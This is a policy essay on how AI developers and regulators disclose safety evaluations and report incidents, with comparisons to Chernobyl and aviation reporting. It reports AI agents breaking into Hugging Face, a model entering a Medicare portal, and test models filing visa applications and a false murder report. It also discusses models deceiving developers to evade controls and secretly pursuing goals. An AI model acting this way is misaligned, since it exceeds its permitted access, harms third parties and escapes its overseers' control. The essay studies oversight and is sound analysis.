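Developers usually publish their own results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. Experts compared the model's abilities with those of sources and specialists of varying quality. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates worked out scenarios, and Anthropic then had them assessed for feasibility.

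Anthropic uses two thresholds for such weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company found it hard to be confident about the lower threshold and applied safeguards anyway. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher one, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

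Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that, on a very literal reading of the higher threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to the people concerned. It meant help closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the threshold. If Anthropic had published only "threshold not crossed", readers would not have known about this choice of interpretation, which they can examine without seeing any biological details.

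The cyber results were harder to check. In its technical account, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched, so it could describe very few of them. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the 244-page system card had no count of newly found flaws, list of them or false-alarm rate. The complaint about the list is weak, because publishing it before the flaws were patched would have endangered users. Publishing a count and a false-alarm rate would have been much safer, and without them outsiders could not tell how many of the reported flaws were real.

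Anthropic later found a way to publish evidence about flaws before it could safely describe them. Its Anthropic disclosure ledger lists a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the text of its description. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and recovering the text from the hash is impractical. Once a flaw is safe to describe, Anthropic can publish the text, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic adds more detail to the ledger as each case progresses. But a hash cannot show that a flaw is serious or that the list is complete. Anthropic also takes the commitment dates from its own records, and some are earlier than the day the hash appeared.

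Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, shows how a company can mark what it removes. It examines whether Mythos Preview might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic gives two reasons for redacting text: it would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. In footnotes, Anthropic attributes several cuts to protecting intellectual property, including one in the discussion of how it checks its training tasks. Readers can therefore judge those cuts knowing that Anthropic made them to keep information from competitors.

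Readers learn less from other redactions. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". In the August report, the company removed its entire account of one incident. It had asked one of its Claude models to review its assessment, and the review called the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the review also argued Anthropic could have published an abstract version of the account. A model built by the company is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic accepted its criticisms as fair and published them.

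Redactions also affect how much people trust the rest of a document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information in August that it did not have to disclose, but his favourable view depended on presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst. Someone who has seen the full text could help settle whether it had.

### European and Californian rules

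In the European Union, the regulator receives a fuller account of safety evaluations than the public does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report must explain the developer's risk assessment and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from showing only examples that make its model look safe.

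The public version can be much shorter. Signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This arrangement relies mostly on the AI Office, which needs enough technical staff to notice when a report is wrong. Signatories also make the initial decision about whether a public summary is needed, and some have a commercial interest in deciding that it is not.

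The code lets developers redact the copy they give the AI Office where national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to withhold the NSA's classified assessment of a model from European regulators, even if the model is on sale in Europe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The developers must include the results and say to what extent they involved outside evaluators. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If they do, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

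The duty to keep the unredacted text is useful because the attorney general can demand it in an investigation and compare it with the public version. Otherwise, nobody in the state government has to read it, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed. The act also doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, how many attempts it must make or what counts as an adequate summary, so a short paragraph might comply even where AISI would have published ten charts.

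### What outsiders can do with the results

The best evidence that outsiders find errors comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

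METR found that this was not accurate. Five employees had first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them, but one had never directly said that the model fell short. METR also objected to the survey's lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", because an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey, and it published reviews of both the original report and the anticipated revision (METR, 2026).

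Publishing the five original answers in the system card helped. But METR learned about the employee who never answered, and saw the survey questions, only through confidential correspondence. Anthropic could have published the questions without helping an attacker, and any social scientist could then have pointed out the problem with the 50% option.

There is also good reason to think developers sometimes publish only favourable results. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. That ranking measured which answers users preferred, but a company could be just as selective with a safety test. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing on any one run, a company that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Readers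 can detect this only if the company has to report every run, and a regulator can enforce that requirement more easily if it knows beforehand which tests the company will run.

Published totals often lack the details needed to interpret them. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached outside systems, the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a public letter what period, models and types of evaluation the total covered. A review that left out the riskiest tests could find very few problems. Buyers comparing products face a similar difficulty. On one cyber benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so a small gap between two companies may reflect the tasks rather than the models.

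There is less evidence that published scores help defenders prepare. About 50 partners with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, then issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. The partners could do this because they had the model and could use it to find particular flaws. AISI's published score may have persuaded other organisations to update their software, as AISI advised, but no public study appears to have measured this.

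### What publication could cost

A criminal might use published safety evaluations to choose a model. No publicly documented case shows an attacker doing this, though attackers rarely explain their choices. The added risk is probably small for models on general sale, because companies advertise what they can do and an attacker can try several in an afternoon.

The risk is greater for a model that anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If an evaluator finds that removing one safeguard makes such a model very good at designing pathogens, even a general description of the finding could direct people to the model. The evaluator should tell the developer and the government before publishing anything.

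Published test items lose value because AI models are trained on text from the internet. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new arithmetic problems to match a widely used public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the strongest models showed little difference. Unpublished tests can also end up in training data. According to The Next Web, the review of Anthropic's August report said that a system for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model trained on the answers to a test of dangerous skills may look more capable than it is, or safer than it is if it was trained to refuse those exact questions.

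Testers can limit this loss by publishing a few sample items and releasing the rest when they retire the test. They should not release old items that contain dangerous instructions, such as a method for growing a pathogen. A regulator or another laboratory could keep those items and rerun the test when someone disputes a result.

A foreign government might also learn what is possible from a score, much as Soviet planners learned from the Smyth Report which methods had worked. There is no public evidence that any government has changed its AI programme because of a published evaluation, though a government would probably not announce such a change. Governments can test publicly sold models themselves, so they learn more from scores for a restricted model, which they cannot test and may want to steal.

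Mandatory publication could also lead companies to run fewer tests, because they would have to publish any alarming results. This concern is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Regulators can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring a minimum set of tests.

These drawbacks mostly come from publishing individual test items and harmful outputs. For a model already on sale, they give little reason to withhold what a test measured, the number of attempts or the main uncertainties. For a restricted model, describing its abilities in words may sometimes be wiser than publishing an exact score.

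### Models used only inside a company

The public cannot ask about a model it has not heard of, and companies often use their newest models internally for months before release. They may never release some of them. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and announced the model on 7 April. For those six weeks, most people could not have known that a model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

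In August Anthropic disclosed another model, which it called "Model 2", in its risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warned that companies may increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because a model that speeds up research is worth more if competitors lack it. They were most concerned about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors, and a company that gains great power unnoticed. They acknowledged that they could not show how close either danger was, because very little public information exists about how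 companies use internal models.

Laws that apply when a company releases a model can easily miss the company's internal use of it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and Europe. They thought that most definitions of "deploy" could cover internal use, but a court might read them more narrowly. The American testing framework is voluntary and its 30-day period comes before release, so a company that never releases a model may never submit it.

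Under a separate rule for internal models, California requires the largest developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request. This is a useful check, but a company could use a dangerous model for nearly three months before the state learns about it, and then only from a summary.

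AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that the US government should require companies to report on their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. It also emphasises that foreign governments have strong reasons to steal such models. Because of this risk, and because nobody outside the company can buy or test the model, confidential reporting is more suitable than publishing detailed scores. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that companies give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal use begins. The public would need much less, perhaps a notice that an unreleased model has crossed a named threshold and that a regulator has the full report. Even that notice might help a thief choose a target, so the regulator could delay it while the company improves its security.

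### How much evaluators are allowed to see

Confidential reports are of little use if nobody can check them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and days rather than weeks to work. For example, AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what this means in practice.

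Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model but receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and learn substantially more about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest, they can examine all of the internal workings and retrain the model. Retraining can reveal an ability that a model's refusals normally hide, so an evaluator with only the lowest access might wrongly report that the ability is absent.

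Giving evaluators more access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators use the model without getting a copy of it. They base this largely on practice in other industries. They acknowledge that some of the most promising tools for letting evaluators study a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

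One proposal is to give evaluators the lowest level of access for minor updates and higher levels for large jumps in ability. That seems sensible, but it requires someone to classify each release before it is tested. AISI got considerably stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. If a developer can call such a version a minor update, it can reduce the access of the evaluators who might have found that it wasn't. A regulator could avoid this by giving evaluators a short period of deeper access to every new version and letting them ask for more.

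A review can also come too late to affect the decision to release a model. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A review this slow can still improve the next report.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company for permission to publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information and, during the trial arrangement, veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. A reviewer who expects to need the company's permission next time may still soften a criticism.

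Reviewers can judge redactions only if they see what was redacted. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted material among several reviewers. Dividing the material limits the damage one leak could do and lets specialists read what they understand best. But if a biologist sees one half and a security expert the other, both may miss a contradiction between the halves, so at least one reviewer should see everything.

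Independent auditors would need a different source of income and a right to publish their conclusions. Pollution control provides good evidence that this matters. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared two groups of auditors. Factories chose and paid the first group, while the second group was assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. The assigned auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

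A government could likewise charge AI developers a fee and assign their evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than it was with Gujarat's pollution auditors, because there are many fewer qualified AI evaluators and some have worked for the companies they would inspect. Repeat checks would also require developers to keep the exact version the first evaluator tested. If a second evaluator got a different score from a newer version, they could not tell whether the first had made a mistake.

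## Reporting accidents and incidents

Testing can miss dangers that appear only once a system is running. The people who run similar systems need to know about these dangers, and so does anyone who can order repairs. Soviet designers knew about serious faults in one type of nuclear reactor years before its crews fully understood them, and one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

### What other stations were not told about Leningrad

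The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor built from graphite blocks and cooled by boiling water. The water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. When more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, which made still more steam. Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core.

*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the worst accident at the first RBMK station, near Leningrad. Early on 30 November 1975, an operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up after a shutdown and makes restarting difficult. To restore output quickly, the crew broke the rules and pulled out nearly all the control rods. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst, and nearly a hundred fuel assemblies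 leaked. Radioactive material reached Scandinavia, but nobody warned the people living nearby.

The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made nuclear weapons. That ministry ran the inquiry. The Energy Ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl and Kursk, but its engineers could neither take part in the inquiry nor read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, went to the control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the station's director had forbidden staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees.

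Yusov and his colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, but a Soviet regulatory commission reached the same conclusion about the secrecy. Its report is an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the UN's nuclear agency. The commission found that the people in charge of running RBMK stations never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident, which officials had blamed on a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel.

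After 1975, the designers added control rods and required crews to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. But crews were not told the full reason for this rule. Anatoly Dyatlov, the Chernobyl engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, that staff thought the limit was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. He had an interest in saying so, since he went to prison over the accident. But INSAG also concluded that the operators did not know the limit's other purpose, which was to prevent the much stronger steam effect that occurred with too few rods in the core.

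### The fault in the rods

In late 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 discovered a second fault. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached beneath it and a column of water below that. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. If many raised rods went in together, an emergency shutdown could at first increase the power. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in fully.

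The project's scientific managers warned that this was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. They proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many of them a crew could fully raise. The chief designer told all the RBMK stations about the effect and promised changes, but he never redesigned the rods, and the stations never adopted the limits he recommended. According to INSAG, many people seem to have thought that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

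On 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. They ran the reactor at much lower power than the test plan specified, with almost all the control rods raised. Then they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and the reactor exploded. INSAG thought the descending rods were probably a decisive factor, but could not be certain what had started the surge.

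That August, Soviet scientists told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the fault in the rods, and INSAG largely accepted their account in its first report. Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the fault in 1987.

Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the regulatory commission, told NEI Magazine that Soviet experts had known all along that the official explanation was wrong. By June 1986 Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's science, had examined 13 possible explanations and confirmed only one, which involved the rods. Steinberg did not know why the government then told the world something else, but he assumed that the weapons ministry wanted to save the industry's reputation. When his commission reopened the question in 1989, the institutes responsible for the reactor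 refused to give it the data recorded at Chernobyl. He obtained the data from the Supreme Court, which had kept the documents from the criminal case.

In 1992 INSAG shifted much of the blame for the Chernobyl accident from the crew to the reactor's design, weak regulation and poor communication. It withdrew several accusations against the crew, including the claim that they had broken a ban on running at low power, since no such ban had existed. It still criticised them for changing the test on the spot. It also called it "reprehensible" that nobody had fixed a long-known fault in the control rods.

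### How much of this was due to secrecy?

The reactor exploded because of its design. Secrecy would not have caused an accident at a sound reactor, and this one would have been dangerous even with a well-informed crew.

Secrecy removed some chances to prevent the Chernobyl explosion. The Leningrad crew had raised nearly all the control rods in a reactor where xenon had built up, and the Chernobyl crew later did much the same. If the Chernobyl crew had known what happened at Leningrad, they would have had a strong reason to abandon the test. The Energy Ministry, which ran the reactors, would also have had grounds to demand repairs from the ministry that designed them.

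But the chief designer had sent the warning about the rods to the stations, so secrecy does not explain why it had so little effect. The designers themselves lacked computer models good enough to calculate how the reactor would behave until shortly before the accident. Steinberg thinks economics mattered more. The government wanted nuclear power so that it could export oil and gas, and Soviet industry could build RBMKs more easily than the safer type, which needed large pressure vessels.

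Even an unclassified safety warning may not reach the people who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to alert its other customers. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a very similar accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half the reactor core.

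The two countries differed more in what happened next. A presidential commission published the story of the missing warning within seven months of the Three Mile Island accident, and American operators then set up an institute to share experience among power stations. After the Leningrad accident, only a small circle of people could ask whether the designers had carried out the inquiry's recommendations, and several of the most important were not carried out. For example, experts at the Kurchatov Institute called for a faster shutdown system in 1976, but the designers installed one only after Chernobyl.

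The secrecy also protected very little. A foreign government could have learned something about Soviet industry from the full inquiry, but an enemy had almost no use for the fact that pressing the shutdown button might raise the reactor's power, which the operators badly needed to know. As at Mayak and Windscale, officials kept a whole subject secret because part of it was military.

### What aviation keeps confidential

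Civil aviation had a similar failure in 1974. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

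The US Federal Aviation Administration started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gives their name so that analysts can ask follow-up questions. NASA then removes the name and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form that contained them to the pilot. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it normally waives the penalty as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot filed the report within ten days. NASA puts many of the anonymous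 accounts in a public database and sends urgent warnings to whoever can fix the problem.

Accidents are reported separately and much more publicly. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the board usually publishes its first findings in about a month and a full report within a year or two. It names the airline and the manufacturer and makes most of its evidence public. The board publishes a transcript of what the pilots said in the cockpit, but the law bars it from releasing the recording. The law also lets parties to a lawsuit for damages use the investigators' factual findings as evidence, but not the board's conclusions.

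Aviation gives far more protection to the person who reports than to the company. Pilots will describe their own errors if they don't lose their licences for it, and passengers can still learn that an airline's aircraft was badly maintained.

Even military aviation can separate confidential accident information from what is made public. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a second investigation that produces a public report. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the confidential statements could be withheld under FOIA. The widows in *Reynolds* could have learned about the missing heat shields from such a public report without reading any surviving crew member's confidential statement.

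### Does confidentiality lead to repairs?

Reasonable evidence suggests that confidentiality increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to fear both punishment and newspaper stories based on freedom of information requests. In 2001 a new law made their reports confidential and ended punishment for honest mistakes. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the air traffic service, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality may not explain the whole increase.

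Collecting more incident reports does not guarantee that hazards will be fixed. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of these cases they had been much closer. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. It closed the route after the investigators published these figures.

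As an invented example, suppose 100 serious faults appear in a year. If everything is confidential, staff might report 80 faults and companies might fix 30 per cent of those, or 24. If everything is public, staff might report only 40, but companies under pressure might fix 70 per cent of those, or 28. If the government protects reporters' names but publishes the faults and the progress of repairs, staff might report 70 and companies might fix 60 per cent of those, or 42. The real percentages are unknown and surely differ between industries, but a government that looks only at the number of reports could easily choose full confidentiality, which leads to the fewest repairs in this example.

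Aviation's reporting methods are not easy to apply to AI. A single pilot is hard to identify among 100,000 reports a year, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers may be able to guess which company a report describes even if the regulator removes its name. If the regulator removes every revealing detail, it may have little left to publish.

### Four sets of rules for AI incidents

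California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required incident reports since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious incidents. The table compares all three with the demand that the White House's Super Intelligence Force made in October 2026.

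| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | A reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report on AI safety |
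| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cyber breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| Super Intelligence Force | Security incidents, loosely described | Immediately | Federal authorities and those affected | No settled rule |

California sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or loss of control of a model, only if this causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Even if no one is harmed, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe,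 unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's law sets a stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls a marked departure from California's.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so a short deadline may still apply to very few events.

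The European code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the problem continues, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks, which lets regulators follow the repair, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

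The Super Intelligence Force issued its demand on 10 October, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* said that the Force called reporting a national security duty but did not explain how it would check compliance or what penalties it might impose. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Users constantly find minor jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so companies cannot report sensibly until the Force tells them which ones matter.

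### Can anyone request the reports?

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The exemption covers the whole report, including the date and the plain description of what happened, and also seems to cover reports from members of the public. State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but do not have to.

Even if a report describes an unrepaired weakness, that is hardly a reason to keep the report's date secret. California in effect gives companies the kind of protection pilots get in aviation. A company can still announce an incident itself, but if it does not, outsiders cannot use a records request to check whether it met the 15-day reporting deadline.

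The annual summary will not help much with this because it combines incidents and omits names. If the state reviews a report in February 2027, the public may not read about it, in anonymous form, until January 2028.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims that the RAISE Act gives wider access to incident reports than California's law, but that access might not extend to the public. A request under New York's freedom of information law could fail, because agencies may withhold trade secrets and information whose disclosure could endanger a person's life or safety.

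In Europe, people can ask the Commission for documents, but it can refuse in order to protect public security or commercial interests, and the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. Reports that American companies send to a federal agency would fall under FOIA. The agency could try to withhold them as confidential commercial information, or classify them if they met the criteria for classification. The Pentagon has asked Congress for the power to withhold controlled unclassified information, which would make it even easier to refuse requests for any reports it holds.

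Federal reporting could also reduce what California learns. The state may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own, even if the federal standard does not require companies to report to California. A company that complied this way could send its reports only to the federal government, and the state's annual summary would leave those incidents out.

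### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed reports on 26 August.

The three days before the first announcement gave Hugging Face some time to secure its systems, and the public did not need the details sooner. The week that OpenAI took to connect the attack with its own agents was more dangerous, because OpenAI could not contain the agents until it suspected them. Better monitoring might have shortened that week, but no reporting deadline would have, because OpenAI could not report its agents' involvement before noticing it.

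On 18 June an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. Keeping the incident from the public for a short time could have been justified if announcing the weakness would have invited other intruders. That reason did not apply to the government, because only it and its contractors could close the gap. Until the report arrived, officials could not search their records for other intrusions or decide whether to warn patients. They also could not begin to assess whether the breach was serious enough that Australian law required them to tell the people whose personal information was involved.

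Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In October the company told the State Department that a test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. None went through. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false murder report to police in Philadelphia.

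News reports differ on why the police learned of the Philadelphia incident late. TRT Haber wrote that Anthropic had hidden it for more than two months before telling the police. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reported that the company had detected the incidents only in late September. If RMF24 is right, most of the delay came from a failure to notice. Either way, the police were uninformed and may have spent time on a murder that never happened. A penalty is the remedy if a company concealed an incident, but a company that missed one needs better records of what its models do.

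The California law was in force throughout, yet it may not have required a report on any of these incidents. No public account links them to a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage. The other ground for a report, deception of the developer, depends on technical findings that outsiders can rarely check. New York's law was not yet in force. The European code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches fits the break-ins better, although a developer could argue it does not apply to a model not on sale in Europe. The Force's demand would cover all the incidents, but it came afterwards and has no stated penalty.

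A lower threshold would catch more of these events, but it would also bring in many trivial ones, and a small office could miss an important report among thousands. One workable trigger might be a system entering someone else's computers without permission, regardless of the damage. The owner of those computers can act on that information immediately, and nobody has to estimate the potential for catastrophe first.

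### Telling people at different times

The people who can limit the harm usually need to hear first and in the most detail. For the Medicare portal, the officials who ran it needed to know the time of the access, the accounts involved and the weakness within hours of the discovery. Patients needed to know only whether someone might have seen or changed their records and, if so, what to do. The government could publish a description of the weakness after repairing it.

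The RBMK operators needed to know that an emergency shutdown could raise the reactor's power. A warning that "a problem with the rods" was under review would not have told them this. The designers could have sent that information within days, along with an order to keep more rods in the core. Residents near the stations could have learned at the same time that the reactors had a safety fault and were running under tighter limits. The engineers could have kept the drawings for the new rods to themselves.

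After an accident with a dangerous virus, different people would need different information. If a laboratory worker caught an altered strain of flu, doctors would need to know at once how it spreads and which drugs work against it. Neighbours would need to know the symptoms and where to get help. The exact genetic changes might be shared only with scientists who have security clearance, because that information would remain dangerous even after the laboratory was repaired. A method for defeating the safeguards of an AI model that anyone can download would also remain dangerous after the developer fixed the flaw.

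Publication "after repair" also has a weakness, because a company can avoid publishing by never making the repair. Chernobyl's designers left the rods unchanged for more than two years after the start-up tests revealed the fault. Google's security researchers deal with this problem by normally giving a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A fixed limit like this would be reckless for a reactor that takes two years to modify, but a regulator could still announce after 90 days that the fault remained and explain why.

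Someone also has to check that the fault has been fixed. Reuters reported that on 3 December, AI companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to incident records could tell whether a company had corrected a fault, but the companies will hire their own auditors, as some of the factories in Gujarat did.

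The public can track whether safety problems are being fixed without seeing the technical file. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes each of its safety recommendations with the recipient's response and indicates whether it considers that response acceptable. If the Soviet regulator had published a similar list, the entry for the control rods could have read "redesign promised, not started" from 1984 onwards, and a foreign intelligence service would have learned almost nothing useful from it.
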